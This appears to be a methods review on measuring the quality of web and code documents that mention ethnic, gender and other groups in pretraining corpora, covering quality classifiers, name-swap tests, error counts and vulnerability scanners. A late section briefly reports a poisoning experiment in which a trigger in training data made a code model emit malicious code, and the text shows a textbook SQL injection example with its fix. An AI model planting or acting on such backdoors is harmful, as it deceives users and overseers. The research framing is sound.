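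### Sentence, paragraph or document

The program can look for a group's name in a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Dodge and colleagues used paragraphs for their sentiment counts, while *Llama 2* and *BeanCounter* report the number of documents that contain each term. A study of quality should score the same text it searches. If a name appears once in a reader's comment under a 3,000-word article, the document's score mostly reflects the article. Scoring only the sentence avoids this and lets researchers compare sentences within one document. However, a sentence is too short for a reliable error count, and most quality classifiers are designed for longer texts, so a paragraph is often a reasonable compromise.

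A document may also mention a group only in passing. Hemmatian and colleagues told their raters to count a post as relevant "even in passing". This rule suits a study of everything a model reads about a group, but it works less well for a study of how well people write about the group, because a travel guide with one line on Tibetans is mainly evidence about travel guides. A simple solution is to record whether the group's name appears in the title or opening paragraph and how often it appears per 1,000 words, then report results separately for documents mainly about the group.

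Long documents are more likely to mention any given group. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the group's name, a 500-word page has a 5% chance of containing it and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. Documents that mention the group will be longer than average, and if the quality measure favours long texts, they will look better for that reason alone. The program should take one passage of fixed length from each document, then search and score only that passage. If it searches the full text and cuts documents to the same length only for scoring, it will still select long documents.

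### Which documents to compare with

Which documents to use for comparison depends on the question. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) distinguishes comparing groups with one another from comparing each group with a background, such as all examples or those about a privileged group. The paper draws this distinction for tests of models, but it also applies to documents.

Documents about another group of the same kind are a closer comparison than documents that mention no group, but the detection method must work equally well for both groups. Suppose documents about two groups both score 10 points below the background, but the word list has a precision of 60% for one group and 95% for the other. If the false matches score the same as the background, the measured gaps are 6 and 9.5 points, a 3.5-point difference even though the two groups' documents are equally good.

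Some documents mention both of the groups being compared. Counting them in both groups' averages makes the averages more similar, while removing them discards most writing about relations between the groups, such as reports on Uyghurs and Han Chinese. Reporting them as a third category keeps that writing in the analysis.

A comparison with a single group can also mislead because that group may be unusual. A better check uses many terms that occur about as often as the group's name, since a rare name may appear mainly in specialist texts, while a common one also appears in lists, menus and advertisements. To study documents about Uyghurs, a researcher could choose 20 other ethnic groups with similar document counts and calculate the same difference for each. If the result for Uyghurs falls in the middle of the other 20, there is little reason to think documents about them are unusually bad,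 even if they score below the corpus average.

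## What do quality classifiers measure, and does a group's name change the score?

A researcher can most easily score documents that mention a group, and the documents they are compared with, by running a quality classifier that a corpus developer has already released. Developers built these classifiers to choose training data, and each one gives higher scores to the kind of text its developers wanted more of. A classifier may also score the same text differently when only the group's name changes, which would produce a gap between groups even if their documents were equally good.

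### How developers build the main classifiers

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu predicts how useful a page would be for teaching. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built it:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rated 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
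2. An embedding model turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. A linear regression learned to predict Llama's ratings from the embeddings of 410,000 of the pages.
4. The team rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3.

At that threshold the classifier had an F1 of 82% on the other 50,000 pages. Llama's ratings were the correct answers, so this figure measures agreement with Llama, not with human readers. The filter cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. It favoured pages about education, history and culture over those about business, entertainment and travel, so a well-written travel guide to Tibet might score below a plain school worksheet.

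DCLM's classifier was trained on examples instead of ratings. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a fastText model, a small, fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages. The score is the estimated probability that a document belongs with the positive examples, and DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of documents.

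Li and colleagues used benchmark results to guide their choice of positive examples. When the positive examples came from Wikipedia, models trained on the selected pages scored 35.7 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 41.0 when they were the instructions and Reddit posts. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data.

Other developers combine classifiers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus uses an ensemble of three and sorts pages into five quality tiers, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. IBM's filter, which Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) describe in *GneissWeb*, combines DCLM's classifier with a second fastText model whose positive examples are mostly synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. The filter also uses a readability formula that penalises long sentences, with different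 limits for science, education, technology and health, where even good pages tend to be harder to read.

A single score doesn't show why a page did badly. *propella-1* uses small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value, information density and commercial bias. When its developers checked 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five tiers, the higher tiers had better writing on average, but even the "high" tier included marketing pages and incomplete texts. propella-1 was tested against labels from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so its own labels may share that model's errors.

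Writing quality and educational value can differ widely. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) applied propella-1 to German university websites. The model rated the writing and presentation as good or excellent on 75% of web pages, but rated the educational value as moderate or high on only 7%. Most of the well-written pages would probably fail an education filter.

propella-1's writing-quality label is closer to the everyday meaning of quality than a FineWeb-Edu or DCLM score. Its developers have published labels for more than three billion documents, but the English web pages among them come from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. A researcher who wants to include low-quality English pages has to run the model on unfiltered text.

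### What a high score means

Classifiers like DCLM's compare a reference set with ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this type would assign:

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

Here p_ref is how common a document of this kind is in the reference set, and p_web is how common it is on the web. Suppose news reports make up 2% of the reference set and 8% of web text. They score 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. If physics puzzles make up 1% of the reference set but only 0.1% of web text, they score 0.91. The puzzles score much higher even though the reference set contains twice as many news reports. A high score therefore means that a text is much more typical of the reference set than of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style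 or subject than to a measure of general quality.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's. The classifier gave many well-formed and informative texts a 0% probability of being high quality, and may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. If a group is mentioned mainly in the news, documents that mention it could score low on such a classifier even when the reporting is careful.

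Single words also affect a document's score. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated how much each word raises or lowers the score from DCLM's classifier. "Why" (+672), "Answer:" (+620) and "ELI5" (+419), the abbreviation for the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, are among the words that raise it most. "Comment" (−466) and "Posted" (−450) lower it, so a thoughtful blog post may score lower because of its date line and comment section.

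None of these classifiers checks whether a page's claims are true, so a fluent question-and-answer page that repeats a falsehood about a group may outscore an accurate news report.

### How a name can move a fastText score

Shum and colleagues could calculate the effect of single words because fastText is so simple. Training gives every word a vector, which is a list of numbers. To score a document, fastText averages the vectors of its words and multiplies each number in the average by a weight. The sum is z, and a standard function converts z to a score between 0 and 1:

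z = w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the document's n words, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Because these steps are linear, z is also the average of the words' separate contributions, w · v.

Take the five-word text "Why is Uyghur music popular", with invented vectors of two numbers each (real ones are much longer) and weights of 1 and 2:

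| Word | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Why | (2, 0.5) | 3 |
| is | (0.4, −0.2) | 0 |
| Uyghur | (1, −1) | −1 |
| music | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| popular | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 2, so z is 2 / 5 = 0.4 and the score is 0.60. If we change only the word "Uyghur" to "Tibetan", and the vector for "Tibetan" is (0.5, 0), the new word contributes 0.5. The total then rises to 3.5, z to 0.7 and the score to 0.67.

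Replacing a name that appears k times changes z by k × (new contribution − old contribution) / n. In a 500-word document with one mention, the same swap would change z by 0.003 and the score by less than 0.001. With 20 mentions, the score would change by about 0.014. Name effects should therefore be largest in short documents and in those mainly about the group.

DCLM's real classifier also gives vectors to pairs of neighbouring words, so a swap would change "is Uyghur" and "Uyghur music" too. It treats punctuation as part of a word, as the colon in "Answer:" suggests, so "Uyghur" and "Uyghur," can contribute differently to the score.

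A name's contribution to the score depends on where it appeared in the classifier's training examples. If "Uyghur" appeared more often in the random web pages than in the instructions and Reddit posts, training would tend to lower its contribution. For rare names, the contribution may be mostly due to chance, because a name that one document in 100,000 mentions would appear in about four of DCLM's 400,000 training examples.

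Because Li and colleagues released their classifier, a researcher can read each name's contribution from its weights. This doesn't work for FineWeb-Edu's original classifier, because its embedding model represents a word differently depending on the rest of the text. Some studies, such as *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, use a faster fastText imitation of that classifier. Names may affect its scores differently, so studies should state which version they ran.

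Changing the names in a text changes its embedding. *What is in a name?* (2025) replaced only the names of people in book plots and found that the altered text's embedding became significantly less similar to the original's in every model it tested. The quality scores could still stay the same, because a regression on the embedding may give little weight to the numbers that changed.

### The name-swap test

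A name-swap test measures how much of a raw difference comes from the name itself. The researcher takes real documents about two groups, exchanges the groups' names, and scores both versions of each document. The names should be about equally common, so that the test doesn't compare a familiar word with one that the classifier has hardly seen. These invented results use the 0–5 scale of FineWeb-Edu:

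| | With the name "Uyghur" | With the name "Tibetan" |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about Uyghurs | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Documents about Tibetans | 1.54 | 1.60 |

With each set of documents under its own name, the raw difference is 1.30 − 1.60 = −0.30. Changing only the name in the documents about Uyghurs to "Tibetan" gives 1.30 − 1.38 = −0.08, which is the effect of the name on the classifier's score. The remaining −0.22 is the difference between the two sets of documents when both say "Tibetan". Changing the name in the documents about Tibetans instead gives −0.06 for the name and −0.24 for the documents. The two splits needn't match, because the effect of a name can depend on the text around it, so a study should report both.

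In this example, about three-quarters of the raw difference comes from something in the documents other than the group's name. That part can come from their source, genre or language. It also includes the classifier's response to other words associated with the group, such as "Xinjiang", which the swap doesn't change.

One pair of names can't show whether "Uyghur" lowers the score or "Tibetan" raises it, but swapping in many other groups' names would. Counting the documents that cross the filter's threshold after a swap would also show how many a name change would add to a corpus or remove from it. For FineWeb-Edu, the average should use unrounded scores, because rounding turns a shift from 2.49 to 2.51 into a whole point and hides a shift from 2.1 to 2.4.

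As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a pretraining quality classifier by swapping group names, so how much a group's name changes the score in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM is unknown. Stranisci and colleagues studied toxicity filters but didn't swap names.

Researchers have used the method on other systems. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a platform for evaluating language models, replaced names and words that signal ethnicity or gender, ran the models again, and counted how many labels changed. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) ran 55,440 swaps on a search model, using 120 pairs of names in 14 short professional profiles. Some pairs differed in ethnicity or gender, while others came from the same group or were matched in frequency.

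The within-group pairs are useful because almost any change of wording changes a score a little. If replacing "Uyghur" with "Uighur" changes the score as much as replacing it with "Tibetan", the classifier is probably responding to the word and not to the group. The search-model study also replaced adjectives, institutions and names with other words, including invented ones such as "Zephyrox". According to the study, these controls aren't neutral, since institutions can have social associations and an invented word removes a recognisable name.

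### Where the test can mislead

Swapping group names can produce text that nobody would write. Replacing "Uyghurs" with "Basques" in a report on Xinjiang makes it false, and a classifier that uses the whole context may give it a lower score because the combination is odd. A fastText model is less sensitive to this because it uses only words and short sequences. Swapping names between groups that appear in similar contexts reduces the problem, as does reporting results separately for documents with few place names.

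A group's name is also a clue to a document's topic. "Roman" suggests ancient history, a subject that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores highly, while "Uyghur" may suggest current news. The test measures the name's total effect on the score, so it can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the subjects that usually accompany it. Either way, swapping the name doesn't change the document's quality.

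Mistakes in finding mentions also cause errors in the swapped text. For example, changing "black" to "Asian" everywhere would turn "black coffee" into "Asian coffee". *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) used real tweets as templates and replaced the personal names that software had found in them. In a manual check of 100 examples, 88% of the detected names were correct, so about one template in eight may have been faulty.

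Personal names indicate a group only loosely. *Dynaboard* took its first names from US mortgage applications, in which every ethnic group included a few people called Anna or Benjamin. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes that the links between names and groups also change over time. A test with personal names shows how a classifier responds to names typical of a group, which may differ from how it responds to the group's own name.

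### Using several classifiers

A gap in quality scores that appears with only one classifier may reflect what that classifier was built to find. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers differ even in the length of the pages they select. In a sample where the average page had about 3,500 characters, Shum and colleagues found that the pages selected by DCLM's classifier averaged 2,500 characters and those selected by FineWeb-Edu's averaged 5,100.

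The classifiers should have different origins. GneissWeb's filter contains DCLM's classifier, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. A better set would be the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and propella-1's writing-quality label. Adding a classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set would help show how much the scores depend on the choice of positive examples. Lucy and colleagues isolated that choice by keeping a classifier's design fixed and changing only its reference text.

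Different classifiers use different scales. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, the median score for English-language hosts was 0.0005 with DCLM's classifier and 0.49 with one of Nemotron-CC's. A gap of 0.01 would be 20 times the median on the first scale but only about 2% of the median on the second, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense.

Percentile ranks make scores from different classifiers comparable. The researcher scores one random sample of the corpus with every classifier, then converts each document's score to a percentile within that sample. If documents about a group have an average percentile of 41, a random page from the corpus outranks a random page about the group 59% of the time. Pass rates add information about the top of the range, which matters most for filtering. They are comparable when every classifier keeps the same share of the sample,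 such as the top 10%. Pass rates at the developers' own thresholds instead measure how much of the text about a group would remain in each real corpus.

A rank correlation shows how closely two classifiers agree on the order of individual documents. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) scored the same French pages with classifiers trained on different sets of languages. In three comparisons with a classifier trained on French, Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's correlation was 0.52 in the weakest case, meaning the two classifiers put about 24% of page pairs in opposite orders. These classifiers share the same basic design, so DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers may well agree less with each other.

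Classifiers whose scores correlate highly across a corpus can still disagree about a particular group, whose documents may be a tiny share of the total. A study should therefore report the group's gap separately for each classifier, with its margin of error and the result of the name-swap test. Suppose that documents about a group average the 52nd percentile on FineWeb-Edu's classifier but the 41st on DCLM's. Averaging the two and reporting slightly lower quality would be wrong, because it is more likely that the group appears in informative articles that don't look like answers to questions. A quick way to check is to read the documents that the two classifiers rank most differently, as Turki and colleagues did with theirs.

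## How are errors in prose and vulnerabilities in code counted?

Error counts and vulnerability scans show what is wrong with a document, which a classifier score does not, because they locate each fault in the text or code, where a person can check it. But some tools flag unfamiliar names as errors, and vulnerability scanners raise many false alarms and miss many real flaws.

### Spelling and grammar

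A spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary, while a grammar checker applies rules or a trained model to whole sentences. A 600-word page with nine errors has an error rate of 15 per 1,000 words.

Suppose the page uses "Uyghur" six times and the checker's dictionary doesn't include it. Six of the nine errors are then false alarms, and the true rate is 5. Adding the group's name to the dictionary helps, but the names of people and places that appear alongside it, such as "Ürümqi", cause the same problem. One solution is to ignore every capitalised word that the checker doesn't recognise, although this also hides misspelt names. Another is to list flagged words by frequency and check the most common ones by hand, since a "misspelling" that recurs on thousands of pages is often a name.

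Grammar checkers can also count accurate quotations as errors. In African American Language, "they be talking" is a regular construction for a habitual action, but a checker built for standard English may mark it as an error. An article that quotes Black residents in their own words could therefore have a higher error rate than one that quotes only officials. Leaving out text inside quotation marks reduces this problem.

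### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a reference language model predicts a text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the text's n tokens, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Garbled sentences usually have a higher perplexity than fluent ones. But a low perplexity doesn't prove that a text is good, because repeated advertising copy is also easy to predict.

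Rare words raise perplexity even when the writing has no errors. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 1/50, the sentence's perplexity is 50. Replacing one token with a rare name that has a probability of 1/50,000 raises it to 71. The same change in a 500-token passage raises it only to about 51, so the problem is worst for short texts and texts with many rare names.

A researcher can leave a group's name in the text but exclude its tokens from the perplexity calculation. The name may still change the probabilities of the words after it, and the name-swap test described for quality classifiers can measure that effect. Perplexity also depends on the reference model. For example, a model trained only on Wikipedia will tend to give forum posts a high perplexity, even well-written ones.

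### Scanning errors and machine translation

Some errors come from how a website produces its text. Dodge and colleagues found that Google Patents, which uses machine translation to turn foreign patents into English, contributes more tokens to C4 than any other website. Of the roughly 90,700 patents from the site in C4, 4,554 came from Japan's patent office, 2,283 from China's and 1,554 from South Korea's. In total, more than a tenth came from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the share of machine translations, because many of these offices also accept translations from the applicant.

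Many older patents existed only on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into text, misspells some words and misses others. Some foreign patents were machine-translated after OCR, so the translation software worked from text that already contained errors.

These errors can look like a difference between groups. Japanese patents often cite earlier ones with phrases such as "Japanese Patent Application", so a search for "Japanese" would find many translated patents. Their errors don't measure how people write about the Japanese. Comparing pages within the same website doesn't solve this, because Google Patents also hosts American patents that needed no translation. But each patent's URL contains its number, which begins with a code for its office, such as JP or CN, so patents can be separated by office.

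Most websites have no such label, so a researcher has to detect the errors from the text. An OCR check looks for typical confusions, such as "rn" in place of "m", and for unlikely sequences of characters. It could wrongly flag the name of the !Kung, a people of southern Africa, because of the exclamation mark. A classifier for machine translation may respond to unidiomatic phrases or to several spellings of one name. Careful English articles about Uyghurs can contain both, since they may quote translated official titles and spell Uyghur names in different ways. A researcher could measure the false-alarm rate for each group by running the detector on articles that journalists wrote in English about that group.

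### Factual errors

None of these measures detects a false statement in good English. A language model can check facts in three steps:

1. It splits the document into separate claims.
2. A search tool retrieves passages about each claim from chosen sources.
3. The model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it.

The error rate is the number of contradicted claims per 100 claims checked. Claims that the sources neither support nor contradict belong in a separate category. Counting them as errors would make text about a small group with few reference works seem less accurate than text about a well-documented one.

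Disputed subjects cause another kind of false alarm. The Chinese government and foreign researchers give conflicting accounts of detention in Xinjiang, so the number of "errors" the model finds in articles about Uyghurs depends on which sources it uses. The checking model may also be less accurate about some groups than others, so people should review a sample of its decisions for each group, including claims it accepted.

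### Where group names appear in code

Most programs have no reason to mention an ethnic group or a religion. When one does, the name may appear in a comment, in a string (text that the program stores or displays) or in test data, such as an invented customer with a stated nationality. It may also appear in the name of a file or repository (the folder that holds a project's code). Elazar and colleagues left The Stack out of their analysis of sentiment around gender, religion and race terms because these terms mostly did not appear in natural language there.

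The context in which a group's name appears can affect the number of flaws. A file that lists the world's languages, including Uyghur, is almost pure data and has few places for a flaw. A registration form with a menu of nationalities accepts text from strangers and stores it in a database, which gives the programmer many chances to make a mistake. A repository for a Uyghur keyboard might contain hundreds of files that never mention the name, all written by the same few people. A study should therefore record where the name occurs and report results for each context separately.

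Data cleaning can also remove mentions of groups. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) deleted comments inside Python functions from The Stack and excluded functions with "test" in their names or non-English characters in their descriptions. These steps suited a study of code quality, but a researcher looking for group names would need to search the original files.

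*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 114 papers, describes evidence that OpenAI's Codex model may not have learned its biases about groups from code comments. Codex wrote comments with biases similar to those of GPT-3, but the GitHub comments that Codex's developers inspected didn't show the same associations.

### How a scanner finds a flaw

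A vulnerability scanner reads code without running it. Consider these three lines of Python:

```python
name = request.form["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes the name a visitor typed into a web form, the second inserts it into a database query, and the third runs the query. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the database returns every user's record. This attack is called SQL injection because the query is written in SQL.

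A safe version sends the name separately from the query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name and never as part of the command.

The simplest scanners match patterns. Bandit, a scanner for Python, has a rule for SQL queries that a program assembles from pieces of text, so it would flag the second line of the unsafe version. It would flag that line even if the first were `name = "Anna"`, which no visitor could change, because the rule doesn't trace where the name came from. Semgrep also matches patterns but covers more than 30 programming languages. According to *QASecClaw* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, most scanners are designed to be cautious. Some may report SQL injection whenever user input appears near a query, even if the program uses the safe version.

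CodeQL can follow data through a program. It starts at a source that an outsider controls, here the web form, and checks whether the data can reach a sensitive operation, here `db.execute`. It would report the path through all three lines of the unsafe example, but it would report nothing if the name were always "Anna". *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), a study of Python code written by language models, ran both Bandit and CodeQL to combine the two approaches.

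Following data through a program works best on complete projects. If the form is in one file and the query in another, a scanner given only one of the files can miss the flaw. CodeQL may also need to compile the code. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) used a collection of 213 vulnerable versions of Java projects that came with scripts for compiling them, but still got results for only 167. Pattern matching is more practical for a corpus of separate files, and Improta and colleagues chose Semgrep partly because it doesn't need to compile anything.

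### How often scanners are wrong

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two scanners with human judgement. Their reviewers examined 1,080 programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed to test for one type of flaw. They judged that 39% contained the flaw their task tested for.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
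|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% |
| Only where both agree | 76% | 30% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of Semgrep's alarms were false. Semgrep still classified 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out.

Errors on this scale would hide most of a real difference between groups. The table implies that CodeQL flags 34% of vulnerable programs and about 11% of secure ones. Suppose that 10% of the files that mention a group are vulnerable, compared with 6% of the comparison files. CodeQL would flag about 13.1% of the files that mention the group and 12.2% of the comparison files, so a true difference of 4 percentage points would shrink to about 1. Semgrep's figures give almost the same result.

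False alarms could also create a difference, because they are more common in some kinds of code. Sajadi and colleagues examined the ten CodeQL checks that produced the most false alarms in their Java projects. Those checks raised 19,456 alerts that didn't match the vulnerability documented in the project. They reviewed 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand. In 29.4% of these, the main reason for the false alarm was that the code ran in a harmless setting, such as a test or a development tool. If group names in code occur mostly in test data, files that mention groups will get more of these false alarms than other files.

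Other studies report much better accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 programs that found only three disagreements with CodeQL. The study used flaw-specific checks that earlier researchers had inspected and corrected. Improta and colleagues judged 97.75% of 400 Semgrep findings to be correct, but most findings in their data were unrelated to security, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Such faults are easier to confirm than exploitable flaws.

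*SecDrift* (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on code written by language models. Bandit flagged 515 programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. Similar rules can produce this overlap even when the flags are wrong, so agreement between two pattern matchers is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a human reviewer.

The group's name should rarely affect a scanner's results, because changing "Uyghur" to "Tibetan" in a comment doesn't change the code's structure. One exception is invisible characters that control text direction. Some scanners flag them because attackers can use them to disguise code, but they also have ordinary uses in files with Arabic, Hebrew or Uyghur text.

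### How common flagged code is

Improta and colleagues ran 686 Semgrep rules on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack and flagged 4.98% of them. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of all functions, had a security problem. The most common security problem was unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds stored data in a way that can let an attacker run code. SQL injection was also among the top five.

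The count depends heavily on the choice of tool. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier study that used Pylint, which also checks style, and found problems in 39% to 97% of Python functions, depending on the dataset. The most common problems were bad indentation and overlong lines. Improta and colleagues had automatically reformatted all their code, so these faults could not appear.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used change histories instead of a scanner to find vulnerable code. They traced files from The Stack v2, a newer and larger version of the corpus, through the histories of nearly all public code. They counted a file as vulnerable if a programmer had later changed it and mentioned an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In the smallest, most heavily deduplicated version of The Stack v2, 19,944 of the 87 million files (0.02%) met this test.

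This method avoids the errors of pattern matching, but it finds only flaws that somebody discovered, catalogued and fixed. People examine popular software more closely, so files from obscure projects would seem safer than they are. In the full corpus, 58% of files never changed after they were created. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that many of these were little used or never used, so their flaws would have gone undiscovered. If a group's name occurs mainly in small personal projects, a count of known vulnerabilities could make the files that mention it look unusually secure.

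### Which rate to report

Longer files have more room for flaws. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), a study of code quality in programs written by language models, therefore divides its counts by lines of code. That choice can reverse a result, as in this invented example:

| | Files that mention the group | Comparison files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average length | 400 lines | 100 lines |
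| Flaws found | 60 | 30 |
| Flaws per file | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Files that mention the group have twice as many flaws per file as other files, but half as many per line. Both rates are correct, but the files that mention the group may be longer only because they contain long lists of countries, which add lines where no flaw could occur. A fairer rate would divide the number of flaws by the number of places where one could occur, for example by measuring the share of database queries in each set of files that the code assembles unsafely.

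Severity also needs to be reported separately, because documents that mention a group could have more flaws in total but fewer serious ones. In the data from Improta and colleagues, 80% of the problems were warnings and 18% were errors, Semgrep's most serious level. Severity levels aren't comparable between tools, and Semgrep can give the same type of flaw different levels in different contexts.

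Whichever rate a study uses, it should record three features of each file:

- **Programming language.** Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, are common in C but rare in ordinary Python. Scanners also have more rules for some languages. Semgrep's largest set is for Python, so Python files may get more flags for that reason alone.
- **Age.** Old code may use methods that were acceptable at the time, such as the MD5 algorithm, which scanners now flag as insecure. People have also had longer to find and catalogue its flaws.
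- **Repository type.** Student exercises, tests and deliberately insecure teaching examples have different standards from software in daily use.

The repository listed for a file in a corpus isn't always where the file originated. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 11% of the files in the smallest version of The Stack v2 appeared in more than one project. For 62% of these, the project listed in the corpus was not the one where the file first appeared. A file listed under a student's repository may therefore be a copy from a professional project, and its date there may be years after it was created.

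### From vulnerable training code to vulnerable output

The review by He and colleagues, published in May 2026, found ten papers that connect vulnerable training code with insecure code from models. One found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than corrected ones. Another, the study by Jahanshahi and Mockus, showed that the flaws are in the corpus but didn't test their effect on a model. The review concludes only that vulnerable training code and insecure model output are associated, except where an individual experiment isolates a cause.

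In an experiment of that kind, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of a small DeepSeek coding model. The first learned from all 4.4 million functions, and the second from the same set without those that Semgrep had flagged or found to contain syntax errors. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. Both did about equally well on a separate test of whether their code worked.

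The published percentages imply that security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to 2,800, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. Semgrep was used both to clean the training data and to judge the results, so flaws it can't detect might not have decreased at all. Because both copies of the model had already been trained on two trillion tokens of other text and code, the experiment shows the effect of cleaning the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining corpus.

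Another experiment in the review is closer to testing whether a name can make code less secure. Researchers deliberately added examples that paired a trigger with malicious code to a model's training data, and the model then produced the malicious code when the trigger appeared. A group's name could have the same effect without sabotage only if it appeared with flawed code often enough in an ordinary corpus for a model to learn the connection. This is one conceivable explanation of CrowdStrike's result.

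## Do documents that mention some groups score lower?

Published studies have found differences between groups, but the direction depends on the filter. In the only study here that tested quality classifiers on mentions, text that named men did worse than text that named women. Most of that study's word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more of the text that named women. Other studies of filtering compare authors or dialects, so they offer only indirect evidence about mentions.

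| Study | What it compares | Groups | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Mentions | Named men and women, Western and "post-colonial" | Two quality classifiers, three toxicity classifiers, two word lists |
| Dodge and colleagues | Mentions and dialect | Terms for gender, sexuality, race and religion; four varieties of English | C4's blocklist |
| Lucy and colleagues | Authors | Website creators, by topic, occupation and region | Ten quality and language filters |
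| Gururangan and colleagues | Authors | US high schools | A copy of GPT-3's quality filter |
| Deas and colleagues | Dialect | African American Language and White Mainstream English | 16 quality, toxicity and language filters |

### Text that names men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the people named in their five Common Crawl samples, all from August 2024, by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial". The post-colonial category relies on country of birth and also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters over the text containing the names and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

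Two of the filters were quality classifiers that followed the design of GPT-3's. Each was trained to distinguish 50,000 reference documents from 50,000 random web pages. The reference documents came from Wikipedia for one classifier and from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, for the other. The removal rates below are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published in March 2026.

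| Filter | Type | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample before filtering | | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| WebText-based classifier | Quality | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| Wikipedia-based classifier | Quality | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| C4's blocklist | Word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | Word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
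| Dolma's hate speech classifier | Toxicity | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | Toxicity | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

With the WebText-based classifier, the gap in removal rates between men and women was 11.5 percentage points for Western people and 9.2 for post-colonial people. With the Wikipedia-based classifier, the gaps were 2.4 and 6 points. Origin made less difference than gender, and its direction wasn't consistent. The WebText-based classifier removed slightly more mentions of Western men than of post-colonial men, while the Wikipedia-based one did the reverse.

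The paper concludes that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most, but its figures include exceptions. Hatebase removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Perspective's rates are almost identical for all four groups, and its rate for post-colonial women corresponds to only about six mentions per sample.

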